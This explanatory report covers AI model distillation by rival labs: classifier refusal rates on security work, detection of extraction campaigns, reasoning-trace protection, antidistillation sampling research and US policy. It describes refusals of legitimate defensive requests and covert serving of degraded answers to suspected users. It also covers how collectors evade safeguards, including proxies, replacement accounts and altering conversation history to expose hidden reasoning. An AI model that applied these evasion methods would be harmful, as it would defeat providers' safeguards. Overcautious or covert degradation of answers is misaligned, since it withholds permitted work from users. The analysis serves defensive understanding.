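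A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests could still produce the high refusal rates that defenders complain about. Suppose the developer's genuine customers send 990,000 harmless requests, of which 20,000 are security work. The classifier would wrongly block 4,950 requests, mostly ones that mention exploits and intrusions. If all of them were security work, it would block about one defensive request in four.

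A stricter setting might stop 99% of the exploit requests but raise the false-alarm rate to 2%. The laboratory would then get 100 exploit answers instead of 500, while the number of harmless requests blocked would rise from 4,950 to 19,800, or about 37 more for each additional exploit answer withheld. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a student model would have learned from the other 400 answers, which these figures don't measure.

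Five hundred answers could noticeably improve a student model. CTF-Dojo did so with 486 transcripts, but all of them recorded successful attempts at complete tasks. The 500 answers that pass a classifier are more likely to be those that look least like attacks, such as an explanation of a crash, and may include hardly any complete exploits.

Long tasks also give the safeguards more opportunities to intervene. If a complete exploit takes 20 steps and the system has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, the whole session gets through with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. In practice the chances won't be fully independent, because a classifier that misclassifies the start of a session may well misclassify the rest. Still, a check that would let through most single questions can be quite effective against a long attack when it is applied at every step.

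Other useful material gets through even when the safeguards work as intended. It includes answers about ordinary programming, and some of that skill may carry over to cyberattacks. It also includes answers that find flaws in source code, because Anthropic now allows such requests at every access level. Anthropic had sound defensive reasons for this change, but it also lets a laboratory collect this kind of security work from an ordinary account, unless Anthropic detects the collection by other means.

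The switch to Opus 4.8 makes the count even less informative, because a blocked request in the example produces nothing, while Fable 5's users may still get an answer from the weaker model. This matters for the allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5. If Moonshot used ordinary accounts and the classifiers worked as intended, any answers it received to requests for exploits came from Opus 4.8, an older model. Kimi K3 could still have learned programming from Fable 5.

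Verified accounts yield far more working exploits per request than ordinary ones. At the completion rates OpenAI reports, a laboratory would need about 21,000 requests to get 500 working proof-of-concept exploits from Astra through an ordinary account, and about 540 with Daybreak Blue. A laboratory could therefore gain more attack skill by misusing a single approved account than by using many ordinary ones.

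## How developers detect and limit the extraction of outputs

Most requests in a distillation campaign look like ordinary work, so a provider that refused them individually would also turn away customers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof. Someone collecting outputs to train a model could send the same request, and leaving out some of the steps would make the answer worse for both.

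Developers can't tell much from a single account either. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each on average. Over three months, that would be seven a day, which is light use for a programmer. Some accounts must have sent far more, but Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by their overall pattern of a huge volume of very repetitive prompts, concentrated on the few skills most valuable for training.

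Refusals can work in a narrow field such as hacking. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's September report on misuse, in which a rival developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills and Fable's safeguards reportedly stopped it. This is one of the few public allegations that a developer deliberately tried to gain hacking skill from another company's model, and Anthropic is its only source.

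### Detecting the pattern

CNAS divides the available signals into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time. The US agencies' September advisory, as reported by Help Net Security, gives examples of suspicious behaviour, such as an account that runs day and night without a pause or a new subscription that reaches its usage limit almost immediately. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and tools to detect coordination between accounts.

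None of these signs is conclusive. A programmer who leaves an AI agent working overnight also produces round-the-clock traffic. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, collectors also adapt by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one and by replacing banned accounts with new ones.

A provider therefore has to recognise a campaign quickly. Javaheri and colleagues thought in September that providers probably recognised campaigns only in hindsight. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic has since said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, and that early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can only measure the campaigns it knows about, so the true reduction may be smaller.

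Even a reduction of that size could leave a useful amount of data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning.

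Stronger defences at one company may also push collectors to another. IBTimes UK cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its controls, and relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report is based on anonymous sources, and nobody has published account records to support it. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. But that campaign began in July, before Astra's release, so it doesn't confirm the newer allegation.

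### Identity checks and shared indicators

Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes collectors had exploited most often. These checks make false accounts harder to open, but they don't stop a real customer from reselling access.

Intermediaries also hide the end user from the developer. CNAS describes "token mixers", such as OpenRouter, which pass each customer's requests to whichever model offers the best price or performance. A mixer can use its own credentials, so the developer may not learn who sent the request. Cloud companies can also limit what the developer sees. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with Anthropic. This protects confidential business data, but it can also keep Anthropic from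 noticing an extraction campaign.

When a collector divides requests among several providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern. The agencies therefore want companies to share IP addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. CNAS notes that privacy promises and legal constraints limit the sharing of live data. Cloud companies also have less reason to act than developers, because they earn money by offering a wide choice of models, including those from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

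Even perfect cooperation would miss some extracted outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with US models through third-party services. Those people were genuine users, so the provider has no campaign to detect or false account to ban. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so the logs are probably better for improving a model's general programming skill than for filling a particular gap in its abilities.

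### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that this offers little protection if a developer keeps training the student model afterwards. They reconstructed approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions did about as well as students trained on the full traces. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large laboratory training a model to write software.

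Anthropic also encrypts Claude's full reasoning before returning it to a customer's program, which sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Some collectors got Claude to reveal this reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company counters this by rejecting a request if the conversation before the encrypted reasoning has changed. This check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface. For four other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, which makes it harder for a collector to move stored conversations to a new account after a ban.

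Limits on extraction also affect legitimate developers, who may need to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through. A developer can have Anthropic drop the affected reasoning instead, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

OpenAI's protection has had problems too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI's service handled reasoning traces, and that the flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

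### Altering answers for suspected collectors

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A provider could vary its answers, limit the depth of the reasoning or reach the correct result by a different route. It could also switch a suspected collector to a weaker model without disclosing the change, so that the collector doesn't know to discard the worse answers. The agencies say Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

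If a provider secretly gives suspected collectors a weaker model, customers it wrongly suspects will also get worse answers without knowing it. In a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which collectors control 2,000, and its detector flags 95% of the collectors' accounts and 0.5% of the others. It would flag 1,900 collector accounts and 4,990 ordinary ones, so more than 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. One of those customers might spend days looking in his own code for the cause of the worse answers.

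Anthropic faced this objection in June over its short-lived plan to secretly limit Fable 5's help with building AI models. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false alarms. It nevertheless called its choice of an invisible safeguard the wrong trade-off and apologised, the blogger Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions altogether. Under the new policy, suspected distillation requests also go visibly to Opus 4.8, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Three months later, the agencies recommended making such switches without notice.

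The agencies' advice partly addresses the objection. Several of the changes they suggest for suspected accounts leave the information correct, and they advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. But a company can only tell the researchers it knows about. A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account could unknowingly publish results for a weaker version. Secretly altering answers is much easier to defend once the company has confirmed that an account belongs to a collector.

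### Making every answer harder to learn from

A provider could avoid having to identify collectors by making all its answers less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to do this without making the answers much worse for readers. Their method changes how the teacher chooses each word. Normally, the teacher picks a word x at random according to the probability p_T(x) it has assigned to it. The new method adds a bonus:

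new probability of x ∝ exp((1/τ) log p_T(x) + λ Δ(x))

Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the method. The bonus Δ(x) estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning to write x at that point. The provider doesn't know what student a collector will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, with parameters θ. It makes a second copy and shifts the parameters slightly, by ε, in the direction g that makes the copy worse at a chosen task. The bonus is then

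Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

A word gets a positive bonus if the damaged copy is more likely to write it than the undamaged one. A student that learns to write such words becomes slightly more like the damaged copy.

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, at a temperature of 1. If the second word gets a bonus of 1 (after multiplying by λ) and the first gets none, the second word's probability rises to about 64%. With the same bonus, a word that started at one in 100,000 would stay below two in 100,000. The teacher therefore still mostly chooses among words that already made sense.

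Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. At one setting, the teacher still answered 70% correctly, but students trained on its answers did worse than without that training. Raising the temperature also spoiled the answers for training, but only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so the provider didn't need to know exactly which model the collector was training.

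Javaheri and colleagues later found that much of the effect disappeared when the student was trained further with reinforcement learning. They tested settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. At 10% and 30%, the students started out weaker, but reinforcement learning brought them almost level with a student trained on unaltered answers, and they did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at 86%, where the teacher itself was very inaccurate. A commercial provider would probably find even the 10% loss unacceptable. The student had only 0.5 billion parameters, but large laboratories also use reinforcement learning, so a defence that fails against such a small student is unlikely to stop them.

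Other researchers have tried to keep the altered reasoning useful to readers or make it less useful for training students. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the teacher's reasoning while keeping its information, which the researchers checked partly with human judges. The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reduced students' scores on a general-knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that a collector is less likely to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher can stay accurate while its reasoning becomes hard to read, so researchers should also measure fluency and usability.

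With all these methods, a student can probably still learn from the altered reasoning if it contains the information a reader needs. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after reinforcement learning, so the reported effects on students may not last. They think defences that examine groups of related requests are more promising, but these defences depend on recognising a campaign while it is running.

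### US government action

In its April memorandum, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

The strongest measure under discussion is to put the laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to US technology. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had neither listed any laboratory in response to distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but because of its alleged role in modernising China's military. A month later,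 Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for the listings and for Congress to pass H.R. 8283, the main bill on distillation.

The measures that have progressed furthest restrict chips and computing power, not model outputs. The table draws on CNAS and four news reports: CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

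| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation by foreign adversaries | Approved unanimously by a House committee in April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks | Announced in October |
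| Chip Security Act | Act against chip smuggling | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill in early December, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports | Same |
| Match Act | Press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of some US chips | Passed by the House |
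| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Require licences for certain shipments to centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to distill at scale. CNAS points out that US servers produce the answers used in distillation, which leaves Chinese laboratories' own chips free for other work. Tighter chip controls could therefore make distillation both harder and more attractive.

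Just Security argues that technical defences alone don't deter the laboratories, which lose little when a provider bans their accounts. It proposes first adding the laboratories to the Entity List, then using emergency powers to stop US cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training. The government could also sanction the operators of proxy services. If the campaigns continued, the government would block the laboratories' access to the US financial system. Just Security acknowledges that Chinese companies have avoided earlier listings by creating new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Tom's Hardware reports that China has already promised countermeasures if Washington uses the allegations to contain Chinese AI developers.

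### Criticism of restrictions

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He suggested an "American distillation regime" instead, in which US developers of open-weight models would also learn from the leading closed models. This would help start-ups that can't afford to train a leading model from scratch, presumably including some that Y Combinator funds. The counterargument is that companies would have less reason to spend billions on new models if competitors could cheaply copy the results. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop he worries that Chinese laboratories could stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost.

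Restrictions on distillation could also harm open research. The Allen Institute used distillation to develop its open-weight model Olmo 3, CNAS notes. CyberScoop points out that NIST would have to define a distillation attack to exclude the sharing that has helped open models progress. In July OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. OpenAI also wants the government to help companies defend against distillation. OpenAI's two positions are compatible if the restrictions target how a laboratory obtained its training data and not the open release of models.

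Critics also accuse US companies of hypocrisy for training on other people's work without permission, which even Just Security calls an obvious counterargument. Thinking Machines, a US company, used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines could obtain its outputs without false accounts or proxies. The comparison therefore weakens the general objection to learning from a competitor's model more than it weakens the complaint about fraudulent access.
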